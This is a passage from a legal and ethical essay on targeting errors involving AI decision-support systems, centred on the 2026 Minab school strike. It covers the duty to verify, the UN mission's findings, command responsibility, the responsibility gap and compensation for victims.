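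Feasibility depends heavily on time, and the attacker sometimes decides how much time there is. Captain Rogers had under four minutes because an aircraft was approaching his ship. The planners of the opening attack on Iran had only days because their own government had set the pace. Surprise is a military advantage, and the definition of "feasible" lets a commander take it into account. It could justify hitting an air-defence radar at once on imperfect information, but it is a much weaker reason to hit a storehouse on the first day when a later strike, made after checking a recent image, would achieve nearly as much.

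If feasible precautions are only those that existing staff can carry out, a government could lower its legal duty by dismissing the people who do the checking. The committee's reasoning in paragraph 29 points against this, since a commander must first establish an effective system. Lawfare accordingly argues that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself violate the law, and that investigators of the Minab strike should consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff contributed. Still, the law does not prescribe how many analysts an army must employ or require a poor country to buy satellites.

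### The reasonable commander

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals in the Hostages case. One defendant, Lothar Rendulic, had withdrawn his army into northern Norway in the autumn of 1944 with Soviet forces behind him. His troops forced the population out and destroyed buildings across the province of Finnmark because he expected the Soviets to pursue him, but the pursuit did not come.

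The judges thought the facts, seen in retrospect, could well show that the destruction had been unnecessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to Rendulic at the time. He had limited information about Soviet intentions, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. They found that he could "honestly conclude" that urgent military necessity warranted his decision. In 1948 they acquitted him on this charge but convicted him of other crimes.

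Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a commander is judged on what he knew. The rule protects him from hindsight, but not if he made no effort to find out. The tribunal required Rendulic to have exercised judgment after considering all the factors and possibilities, and it accepted that he could not have learned much more by reconnaissance. The case predates the written duty to verify by almost thirty years.

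The ICTY made the objective side of the test clearer in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. When a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. To judge proportionality, the court asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian harm. An attacker who ignored information he had would not satisfy this test, even if his belief was honest.

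States have said much the same in their declarations. Britain's refers to the commander's assessment of information from all sources that is "reasonably available" at the relevant time, and Germany's rules out judging by hindsight. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes that the target is lawful.

"Reasonably available" information includes more than what the commander was told, but it is hard to say how much more. On the Vincennes, the airliner's true altitude was on a display in front of the captain's adviser on air threats. It was readily available, but Captain Rogers had a surface battle to fight and a trained man whose job was to read that display. At Minab the information was harder to reach, in an unconnected analyst tool and on the open internet, but the staff had days to find it.

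These rules allow a commander to rely on other people. In Hardwig's terms, his reasons may concern the source rather than the target, as long as they are good. He must have grounds to trust the source on this kind of question, he cannot ignore signs that it is wrong, and he must use a better source if one is practicably available. In the Kunduz litigation, the German courts accepted that Colonel Klein had met this standard with an informant, a video and repeated telephone calls. Another court could have weighed his refusal of a low pass differently under the same law.

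### Whether a machine changes the duty

Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the duty to verify extends to the machines that process the information. She says commanders who use an AI decision-support system must critically assess the system's reliability as well as the target, and that putting a person at the end of the process is not enough if opaque or poorly validated software has filtered what that person sees. She bases this requirement on either the duty to verify or the separate duty to take precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. Wolf's argument that the duty to verify covers every stage of target identification leads to a similar conclusion.

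This looks more like an old requirement applied to a new source than the expansion of the duty that Gbele describes. If a commander must check an informant's reliability, it would be odd to exempt a program that supplies the same kind of information, and few lawyers would dispute this. How far a commander can check the program is a harder question. A general cannot retrain a classifier or read its weights, but he can ask whether anyone has tested it on this type of target, how many of its flags were wrong, and which checks it does not perform. Before the war with Iran, asking which checks Maven did not perform might have corrected the belief at Centcom that it would flag stale intelligence. Much of the remaining work falls to the people who buy and test the system, years before the commander uses it.

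Gbele also asks whether relying on a system can count as taking all feasible precautions when its internal processes are hard to examine. An absolute objection to opacity would also rule out relying on human judgment, because people cannot fully explain their own judgments. A system whose error rate has been well measured under the relevant conditions could be a better basis for a decision than an articulate analyst with no measured record. Opacity matters legally when it prevents staff from checking a particular result or judging whether two sources are independent.

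#### Proportionality

A commander who has identified a genuine military objective must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If it would be, the attack is unlawful. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, the alternatives and the state of the battle, and no common unit exists for comparing that advantage with civilian harm. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that the speed and volume of machine recommendations can erode the deliberate human judgment on which this standard relies.

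Her concern would remain even if the machine identified every target correctly. A commander with a list of a thousand genuine military sites would still have to assess the likely harm to civilians near each one. A failure to verify can also make that assessment meaningless. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have expected little harm to civilians, and the strike would have passed the assessment on that false premise.

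Whether Dorsey is right depends partly on facts that experiments could establish, such as whether officers who receive many recommendations consider each one less carefully. The legal standard also raises a problem because it is based on what a reasonable commander would do. If most commanders approve targets in seconds, a court might come to regard that as normal practice. A court could still find the practice careless, however common it is, by relying on the Galić judges' phrase about reasonable use of information.

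Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises the related concern that habitual use of decision-support systems makes civilian harm seem normal. The legal tests mostly examine one attack at a time, so the total harm can grow with the number of attacks even if each decision is lawful. Paragraph 29 partly addresses this, because a commander who learns that his system is failing often can no longer call it effective.

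#### Judgment before the attack

Other lawyers hold that the existing precautions are enough and don't require a person to judge each target as the weapon reaches it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, made this case in 2013. They argued that the people who plan the mission and launch an autonomous weapon must comply with the rules, but can do so beforehand by limiting where it operates and what it may attack. On this view, they may not use it if another available weapon would spare more civilians without giving up military advantage. By the same reasoning, they might have to use it if it were the weapon that would spare more civilians.

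This conflicts with the view that the law requires human judgment at each attack, though much depends on what counts as an attack. If a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for two hours and it destroys six vehicles, he may have launched one attack or six. If it is one, he can verify in advance that anything in the valley matching the target profile will be military. If it is six, somebody has to "plan or decide upon" each, and it is hard to see who that could be after launch other than people who are no longer watching. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle how many there were.

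The duty to cancel or suspend an attack raises the same difficulty, because it depends on a mistake becoming apparent to somebody. A gunner can't recall a shell either, but it lands soon after his decision, whereas a searching weapon may strike long after the facts its commander relied on have changed. Supporters of the existing rules can reply that the commander must choose a period short enough for his information to stay valid. In many cases, they and their opponents would then support the same restrictions. They would still disagree about a weapon that had proved more accurate than soldiers over long periods, because supporters would accept it and their opponents would object to the missing human judgment.

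#### Unreliable weapons

On a further argument, some weapons would be prohibited whatever precautions the commander takes. Article 51(4) of the Protocol bans attacks that use a means of combat which cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. It counted a weapon as unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects.

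The ICTY had applied the ban on indiscriminate attacks to an unreliable weapon that used no software. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb from close to the rockets' maximum range. The rockets were unguided and carried cluster bomblets, and at that distance they could land about a kilometre from the aiming point. In 2007 the judges in the Milan Martić case found that the rocket, given its characteristics and the range, could not hit specific targets, and they treated firing it into a densely populated city as an indiscriminate attack.

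The judges assessed the rocket together with how the attackers used it, and the same approach suits a weapon that sometimes misidentifies targets. The hypothetical tank-hunting weapon would almost certainly hit no tractors at the front, but it would hit as many tractors as tanks in a farming district at harvest time. The second use looks rather like firing the Orkan at Zagreb, but calling the weapon indiscriminate everywhere would also ban its use at the front, where it endangers hardly any civilians.

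The comparison is imperfect because the Orkan missed what its crew aimed at, while a classifier may direct a missile very accurately at the wrong thing. The ICRC treats the inability to foresee what a weapon will strike as an inability to direct it. This seems to fit the purpose of the rule better than the argument that a classifier-guided missile can be "directed" and that its errors belong under the duty to verify. No treaty gives an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. Even if lawyers agreed on one, they would need trial results to apply it.

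Lawyers disagree about what the law counts as one attack, whether it requires a human judgment for each attack, and whether identification errors can make a weapon indiscriminate. Most of their other disagreements are about facts: how often a given system is wrong, how well people supervise it, and whether its users knew its limits. Better testing could considerably narrow the factual disagreements but would not affect the legal ones.

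### Applying the rules to Minab

The school was a civilian object on 28 February 2026, regardless of its past as part of a naval compound. It is harder to determine whether the Americans who planned the strike did everything feasible to establish its civilian status.

The public evidence suggests that the attackers did not meet their duty to verify the target. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* cites Janina Dill of Oxford University on that duty and notes that the attackers used a guided missile, which implies that they chose the target, a fixed building, in advance. Just Security adds that the United States had access to the area from the air, that unclassified satellite pictures showed the building's conversion, and that feasible verification requires target data that is at least reasonably current. It finds the strike difficult to reconcile with the duty. Human Rights Watch went further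 within two weeks of the strike, calling it a violation that could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake".

Gbele relies on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from open sources alone, so military staff could presumably have done so too. This is good evidence but slightly unfair to the staff, because the journalists knew which building to examine, while Centcom had more than 1,000 to consider. Still, at the ten minutes per site assumed earlier, a small team could have looked at all of them in the days available.

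The best defence is that each person reasonably relied on the one before. A lawyer reading a consistent file had little reason to suspect that the site was a school. That may well excuse the lawyer, but the duty applies to everyone who plans or decides on the attack, and somebody in that group knew or could have learned how old the entry was. It would therefore matter a good deal whether the command carried out formal vetting. Maven changes little here, except that anyone who relied on it to detect stale entries would have to show they had reason to believe it could.

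The later missiles raise the question of whether the attackers had a duty to cancel or suspend the attack. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and telephoned their parents, and the second strike hit that room. If anyone controlling the attack learned in time that children were there, that person had to stop it if possible. If the missiles were already on their way under a fixed plan, the attackers had to take precautions earlier. The public evidence does not show what the attackers could see between impacts.

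#### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusions on the strike (UN summary in Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had attacked the school and had failed to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). It classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The same report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

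An attack can be indiscriminate in law even if a precise missile hits its intended target, because the term also covers attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. The finding that the strike on the school was indiscriminate therefore implies nothing about the Tomahawk's accuracy. The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

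The mission also considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target to be more than negligence. In a passage quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it wrote that the United States directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly about that possibility.

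The legal assessment depends on what the attackers were aware of. Someone involved may have known that the building might be a school, but the public evidence for this is thin, since the analyst's 2019 note apparently never reached the commanders. The evidence is stronger that the attackers knew the database contained many old entries and attacked using it without proper checks, because government auditors had criticised the database in 2020 and intelligence officials knew how old such records could be. Whether such general knowledge amounts to awareness of a substantial risk at one particular site is a question of both law and fact, and the answer would depend partly on how common the errors were.

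Lawyers already disagreed about this before the mission reported. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It considers the failure at Minab so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they had at least accepted the risk. While the military inquiry was still at an early stage, Just Security argued that a targeting error based on outdated entries would fall well short of the intent required by the International Criminal Court's statute. The disagreement is partly legal, because the ICTY accepted recklessness in Galić's case and the International Criminal Court's statute uses stricter language. The mission applied a standard of reasonable grounds to believe, which is lower than the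 proof a criminal court would need to convict.

The mission had asked the United States for information and meetings, and Lotz reports that it received no response. Gulf News reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding. Admiral Cooper had told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that mistakes happen. His statement denies a deliberate attack on a school but does not rule out recklessness, because a person can be reckless about a result he does not want.

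The mission's account of the intelligence also differs from that of the American press. According to The Straits Times, the mission said the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg and the New York Times traced the strike to the old database entry for a naval facility. The two accounts are compatible if a report placed the commander somewhere in the compound and the old entry wrongly included the school in that compound. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence.

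The planners had to verify different things depending on whether the target was a naval building or a man inside it. If it was the building, they had to establish what it was used for, and they had days to do so. If it was the man, they may have had much less time, because he could leave. But they would then have been considering who was inside that morning, and they next had to find out who else was there on a school day.

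## Who is responsible when the information was wrong

An army can break the duty to verify without any individual committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. Under Article 30, a person knows of a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who orders a strike on a building he believes is a naval store intends to destroy the building. If it turns out to be a school, he has killed children, but he neither meant to attack civilians nor knew he was doing so.

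Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Under Article 32, it excuses a person only if it removes the mental element of the crime. An honest belief that the building is military removes the intent to attack civilians. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, instead ask whether relying on an AI's faulty output was a reasonable mistake. That test seems too strict for the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, because an officer who foolishly trusts an old database entry may still honestly believe it. Reasonableness matters mainly as evidence, since a court will find it harder to accept that he really held a very foolish belief.

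### Seeing the risk and going ahead

The hard cases involve people who suspected the information might be wrong. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without good reason. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness in Galić's case, but Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, say the ICC's rules exclude it. They say the ICC requires "virtual certainty" about consequences, citing its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. A commander who thought a building was probably military but might be a school would fall well short of that standard.

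Scharf and Bazzy use the same judgment to argue for wider liability. The court convicted Katanga as an accessory because he knowingly supplied weapons and support to the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. By analogy, commanders, programmers and procurement officers could be accessories if they knowingly contributed to a targeting system that was likely to produce unlawful attacks. Scharf and Bazzy call the software itself a "digital co-perpetrator".

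The analogy is weakest on purpose. The provision the court applied to Katanga concerns a group acting with a common purpose, and his fighters meant to attack the villagers. A targeting staff that tries to hit military sites but misidentifies some has no common purpose of attacking civilians, and software has no purpose of its own. The argument would be stronger against a staff that no longer cared who was in the buildings.

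Long target lists raise a different problem. A commander with the hypothetical list above has little doubt about any one site but is certain that attacking the whole list will hit civilians. Article 30 does not say whether a court should judge his knowledge site by site or across the whole list. A prosecutor would normally have to prove intent or knowledge for a particular attack. Artillery officers, too, have always known that some of their shells would land in the wrong place.

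### Soldiers who commit crimes and machines that malfunction

Command responsibility can make a commander liable for crimes he neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, he is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report them. The crimes must also result from his failure to control his forces properly. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Buchan and Tsagourias note that it is also stricter than the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, because the tribunal asked whether the commander had information that put him on notice, while under Article 28 he is expected to seek that information out.

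The doctrine suits cases like the murders committed by Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, describes how Green and others in his platoon left their checkpoint, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form that asked about his interests, he listed only that. His superiors did not want the murders, but they had ample warning and could have taken away his rifle. Schieman blames them morally, but notes that American military law has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders on this basis.

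When a machine malfunctions, a superior may have ignored warning signs, but no subordinate has committed a crime. A weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no intent or knowledge in the ordinary sense. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. One is to say that a weapon "knows" what its sensors recognise and what its program predicts. The other, which they prefer, is to read "crime" in Article 28 as the forbidden act, without requiring a guilty mind. They point out that a commander must stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians even if no court could convict the soldier.

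That example isn't quite comparable, because the impaired soldier sets out to shoot civilians, while the weapon was searching for tanks. Attacking civilians is a crime largely because the attacker intends to hit them. If Article 28 ignored the attacker's state of mind, honest mistakes by human subordinates would also count as crimes. Colonel Klein's superiors could then have been liable for his mistake at Kunduz if they should have foreseen it.

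Buchan and Tsagourias offer a partial answer. They regard command responsibility as punishment for neglecting a duty to supervise, rather than for sharing in a subordinate's crime, so the subordinate's guilt matters less. The Yugoslavia tribunal took much the same view, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes the commander responsible "for" the crimes, which suggests that a crime must have been committed.

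Buchan and Tsagourias's account of what supervision requires is useful even if their analogy with soldiers fails. They expect a commander to make sure someone has tested the weapon, to limit where and for how long it operates, and to withdraw it after an error until the fault is fixed. The commander can't plead ignorance of technology. He may have little control after launch, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Its operators could not contact it because the plant's network had no connection to the internet. In such cases, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest, the commander might have to warn the enemy that a weapon on its network is about to do something criminal.

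Jenks and Roff are less optimistic in *AI Enabled Weapons*. They think the "should have known" standard becomes impossible to meet with such weapons, because it requires a commander to watch his subordinates and spot the signs of a coming violation. They would ask instead whether fellow officers would consider his use of the weapon reasonable. This test would require armies to train officers widely in which conditions and risks suit each system. If an approved weapon's violations were foreseeable, Jenks and Roff would hold the officials who reviewed it criminally liable, not the commander.

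The three proposals differ most on how far liability should extend beyond the battlefield.

| | The commander | People who built or approved the system |
|---|---|---|
| Scharf and Bazzy | Liable for "digital subordinates" | Liable too, as commanders or accessories |
| Buchan and Tsagourias | Liable if he had effective control and should have known | Programmers only in exceptional cases, and approving officials not at all under this doctrine |
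| Jenks and Roff | Judged by what his peers would find reasonable | Approving officials liable if the violations were foreseeable |

Jenks and Roff's proposal comes closest to matching blame with knowledge, because an official who saw the test results may know about faults that a commander in the field could not discover. But it would need new law, and it would have to avoid blaming an official who approved a weapon for use in the desert if a commander then used it in a city.

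A decision-support system fits the existing doctrine a little better, because a human subordinate still approves each target. A commander who learns that his officers spend 20 seconds on each name has the kind of warning Article 28 concerns. Scharf and Bazzy argue, reasonably, that responsibility for Lavender should extend to those who authorised such reviews. A prosecutor would still have to show that the officers' approvals led to crimes rather than honest mistakes.

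### The responsibility gap

The moral argument does not depend on the wording of a treaty. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
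3. The programmer designed the weapon to make its own decisions and did not control this one.
4. The commander did not control the decision either.
5. The machine is not something that anyone can meaningfully blame or punish.
6. So nobody is responsible, and Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests, because it concerns machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and that the officer who gave the order remains responsible. The tank-hunting weapon described earlier, with its known error rate, looks much more like the artillery. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

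Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the fourth premise. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would reliably bring it about and the outcome would reliably not happen unless he gave that order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it might not have bombed them. But he does control whether a drone that might bomb somebody is in the region. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk of harm and can be responsible for taking it.

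Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would deny that he bears some responsibility. A commander usually has better intentions, so Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The team leader may not deserve blame, but Himmelreich considers him answerable, meaning that others can demand that he explain his decision and that he may owe the families an apology.

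This reply works well against the claim that nobody is responsible in any sense, but it is weaker when a commander does not know how large the risk is. Himmelreich expects armies to test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is, but the Patriot crews in Iraq had not learned from their training that the system misclassified aircraft. They could decide whether to take the risk, but they had a poor idea of how large it was. Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who could have chosen not to use the weapon. If a general ordered a captain to use it, the general should do most of the explaining.

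Sparrow's first premise is too strong if it requires somebody to blame for every wrongful death, as a defender of his could say justice does. Neither the German prosecutor after Kunduz nor the American inspector general after Kabul found a crime. If every such death needed a culprit, an army that made honest mistakes could not fight a just war even with rifles. If the premise requires only that someone answer for the death by explaining it, a commander can usually do so.

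Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest closing the responsibility gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. They call this a "blank check". A general who agreed to this would still not be guilty of an error he could not have prevented, and punishing him for it might only make him a scapegoat. The agreement could still be useful, because a general whose career depended on a weapon would presumably ask to see its test results before signing.

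### Many hands

Himmelreich deals with one commander giving one order, and he admits that real armies are more complicated. Sometimes so many people contribute to a harm that each person's share seems too small to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. At Minab, the contributors included the reviewers who left the database entry alone, the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams, the staff who overestimated Maven and the leaders who wanted more than 1,000 targets struck in a day. None of them needed to intend a child's death, and several could truthfully say that someone else might have caught the mistake.

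A reviewer who skips a check can say of any single strike that checking would probably have made no difference, but this excuse is often worse than it sounds. Suppose that five reviewers look at each target and that each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing an error. Of 100 wrong targets, about 17 get past all five. If one reviewer stops looking, about 24 get through, which means about seven more wrongful attacks. If all five stop looking for the same reason, all 100 get through.

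If all five reviewers read the same faulty file, much of the blame moves to whoever designed a review in which five people repeated one check. Scharf and Bazzy respond by extending liability to nearly everyone involved, including developers, whom they describe as *de facto* commanders. This stops people from escaping liability by blaming one another, but it uses the word "commander" very broadly, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what each person knew or should have known.

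Wrong information passed through many people before autonomous systems existed. Dozens of people handled the reports from the Gulf of Tonkin, and no computer made a recommendation. Software adds some people who are harder to hold responsible, such as a contractor's engineers, who may have written the relevant code years before the war and never heard of the target.

### Is an opaque machine any different from a soldier?

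Opacity alone is not a fault. A commander cannot see into the mind of an analyst or a scout, but he is justified in relying on them because of their training and record. An equally good record often does not give him equal grounds for trusting an opaque machine. Some people assume that it does, and conclude that machines change nothing and that a commander who relies on such a machine is no more to blame when it fails.

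Suppose a scout and a classifier both correctly identify 95% of vehicles in trials, and the army then moves them to a country where farmers drive old military trucks. The scout will make more mistakes at first, but he can see that something is odd, and he knows his job is to find the enemy, not trucks. The classifier may go on labelling every truck as a target, with no drop in its confidence scores. The scout's trial record was therefore a better guide to how he would do somewhere new than the classifier's identical record was.

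Schieman makes a similar point about lost communications. An officer who loses contact with his soldiers can expect them to work out what he would have wanted. The American Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, could only recognise the sound of a Soviet submarine and fire a torpedo at it. If peace had broken out while it lay on the seabed, it could not have inferred that its commander had changed his mind. Commanders could trust it to work as designed, but they had to supply all the judgment themselves when they chose when and where to use it.

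People can also answer questions about their reports, as Captain Herrick did, and can refuse orders. A language model can answer questions too, but its explanation may sound convincing without describing what actually produced its output. A soldier who sees children at a target may hold his fire. A program can also stop an attack when it detects children, but only if somebody foresaw the situation or trained it on enough similar ones. An army may, however, get less benefit from its soldiers' consciences than it should. Justin Watt, a private in Green's unit, risked his life to report the murders after learning of them second-hand, and his battalion commander talked about charging him with making a false statement.

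Punishment probably matters less than it first appears, since it does little to prevent honest mistakes. Its main value may be in showing victims that somebody has answered for what happened, which punishing a program would not do.

Machines also have advantages, since an army can test them repeatedly and keep a record of what they did. If engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy, whereas retraining 1,000 soldiers takes months. But Scharf and Bazzy warn that a system may have changed by the time investigators examine it, so the record is of limited use unless the army has kept the version that was running during the incident.

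A commander may have better grounds for trusting a well-tested machine than for trusting a stranger, but somebody has to produce the evidence first. Officers can assume that a new lieutenant knows what a school is, but they need evidence that a machine does. A commander who trusts a machine without such evidence is making a mistake, even though the same trust in a lieutenant would be reasonable.

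### When relying on the source is itself the fault

Suppose a ship's captain hits a rock that is missing from his old chart. He could not have seen it in time, but he may be to blame for leaving port without a newer chart. Himmelreich describes tracing theories, which hold that a person can be responsible for a harm beyond his control if it can be traced to an earlier choice he did control. These theories help in judging commanders, who are often least able to check their information when they decide to strike.

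If Captain Rogers was at fault, it was more likely for pursuing the gunboats into Iranian waters than for relying on his crew's reports once he was there. At Minab, the fault may lie mainly with the people who ordered a pace too fast for anyone to check the old entries.

A person is at fault for depending on a source he cannot check when he had a real alternative, such as waiting or using another source, and knew or should have known how weak his grounds were. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this to weapons, saying that reasonable commanders would not use one that they cannot reliably predict or "have not tested". They would also fault a commander for ignoring an available software update that made the weapon better at telling civilian networks from military ones.

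Urgency can excuse a crew for using an untested interceptor against a real missile attack, because doing nothing would be worse. An officer who uses an untested program to find people who will still be there next week does not have that excuse. He could not have known that a particular name was wrong, but he knew that nobody had measured how often the program's names were wrong.

Law and morality both must avoid rewarding ignorance. If liability depends only on what people actually knew, an official has a reason not to commission a test that might embarrass him. A "should have known" rule removes much of this incentive, if courts are willing to ask what the missing test would have shown.

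### Paying victims when nobody is guilty

A family whose house was bombed by mistake may wait years for an inquiry into who knew what, then learn that nobody committed a crime. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the family should be compensated anyway. She first proposed this for autonomous weapons in 2016, because such a weapon might sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to civilian harm in armed conflict generally. States would have to pay whether or not the attack was lawful, just as a company may have to compensate people for an industrial accident without having committed a crime.

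International law already obliges a state to make reparation if it breaks the law of armed conflict. It does not oblige a state to pay for lawful accidents, and individual victims usually have no court where they can claim even for unlawful attacks. Any compensation they receive therefore depends on politics. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The rate was 300,000 dollars for each victim who had earned a wage and 150,000 for each of the others. The families at Kunduz received 5,000 dollars for each death.

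Crootof's broader version has an advantage over the original because it covers all civilian harm. If states had to pay only for errors by autonomous weapons, a family hit by an autonomous drone would receive money and a family hit by Colonel Klein's bombs might not. An army could also avoid paying by having an officer press a button for each target. The broader version removes that incentive. It also requires a family to prove only that the attack harmed them, not what somebody believed about a database, which is the question that makes these cases so hard to resolve.

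Even that can be difficult to prove, as it was after Kunduz, where nobody could establish how many civilians had died. A state that must pay for each civilian killed also has a reason to claim that the dead were fighters, or to deny that the missile was its own. Crootof's scheme would therefore need investigators who are independent of that state.

Critics can object that payment turns killing into a fee. That is a real risk if compensation replaces prosecution, but the scheme is meant to work alongside criminal law, just as a careless driver can be both sued and prosecuted. A harder objection is that a country defending itself against invasion might have to compensate the invader's civilians for lawful attacks. An enemy might also place civilians near military sites to make attacks on those sites more expensive. A treaty could reduce the payments in such cases, but this would bring back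 some of the arguments about fault that the scheme was meant to avoid.

States may refuse to join a compensation treaty. Scharf and Bazzy observe that governments are increasingly reluctant to accept binding rules on warfare, and report a fear among experts that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them. They raise this as an objection to strict criminal liability, but it also applies to compensation. A government could still set up its own scheme, with fixed rates and a right of appeal, without waiting for a treaty.

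Crootof also expects compensation to make armies more careful. In the invented list, a second, independent check removes 16 of the 20 remaining civilian sites. Checking the 920 sites still listed at ten minutes each would take about 153 hours and cost about 15,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. If each wrongful strike killed five people, the check would save 400,000 dollars in payments at the Kunduz rate and 24 million at the Flight 655 rate. Even at the Kunduz rate, the check saves far more than it costs, so raising the payments would not by itself change much. The payments would have to affect the people who decide whether to do the check, for instance by coming out of the command's own budget.

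## Ways to make information checkable

The commanders who approved the Minab strike may have been warned that their information could be outdated. In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the Pentagon's target-development system had marked some of its records on Iran as years old and in need of rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any marked site before it could go on the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report. Senior officers reportedly approved some of these sites anyway, including the school, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". American officials neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

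Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described staff who relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. Their account and CNN's can both be right if the officers who put sites on the list saw the warnings and the people who later reviewed the list in Maven did not. If CNN's sources are right, there was a safeguard against old data, but it failed because senior officers could easily override it.

### The age of an entry

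Showing the source and date of every item would help with records that go out of date unnoticed, such as the Kandahar log during the Uruzgan strike. The screen would show who supplied a label such as "naval facility", when they supplied it, and how old the newest supporting picture is. Software can attach these details to new records with almost no extra work, but somebody has to reconstruct them for old ones.

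The date shown has to be that of the evidence rather than the latest review, because a review can repeat an old mistake. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised concerns. If each revalidation had reset the date, the display would have shown the school as a recently confirmed naval facility, which is worse than showing no date.

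Warnings also become less effective if most entries carry one. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If 700 of 1,000 sites carry a warning (an invented figure), an officer who holds back every flagged site loses most of the opening attack, so he will probably start approving them in bulk. Putting old entries for sites in towns at the top of the list would help, because a building in a town is more likely to have changed its use than a runway.

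Automatic expiry would remove an old entry even if nobody noticed it. An official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that after specialists enter a building in the database, nobody may review it again until someone considers a strike. Under an expiry rule, the building would be removed from the target list after, say, two years unless an analyst reconfirmed it from new evidence. A list of 10,000 sites would need 5,000 checks a year. At half an hour each, the checks would take about one and a half full-time analysts. The actual workload could be much higher, since American agencies took more than a year to update several thousand targets in North Korea.

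Expiry should apply only to targets. If entries on the no-strike list also expired, a hospital could lose its protection because an analyst was too busy to renew its entry. There seems to be no published trial of an expiry rule, and a government that wants a large first day of strikes can suspend it. The rule could at least slow overrides by requiring a named officer to renew each site separately and write down why. If the officer gave expediency as the reason for renewing a site with old imagery, he could hardly claim later that he saw no risk.

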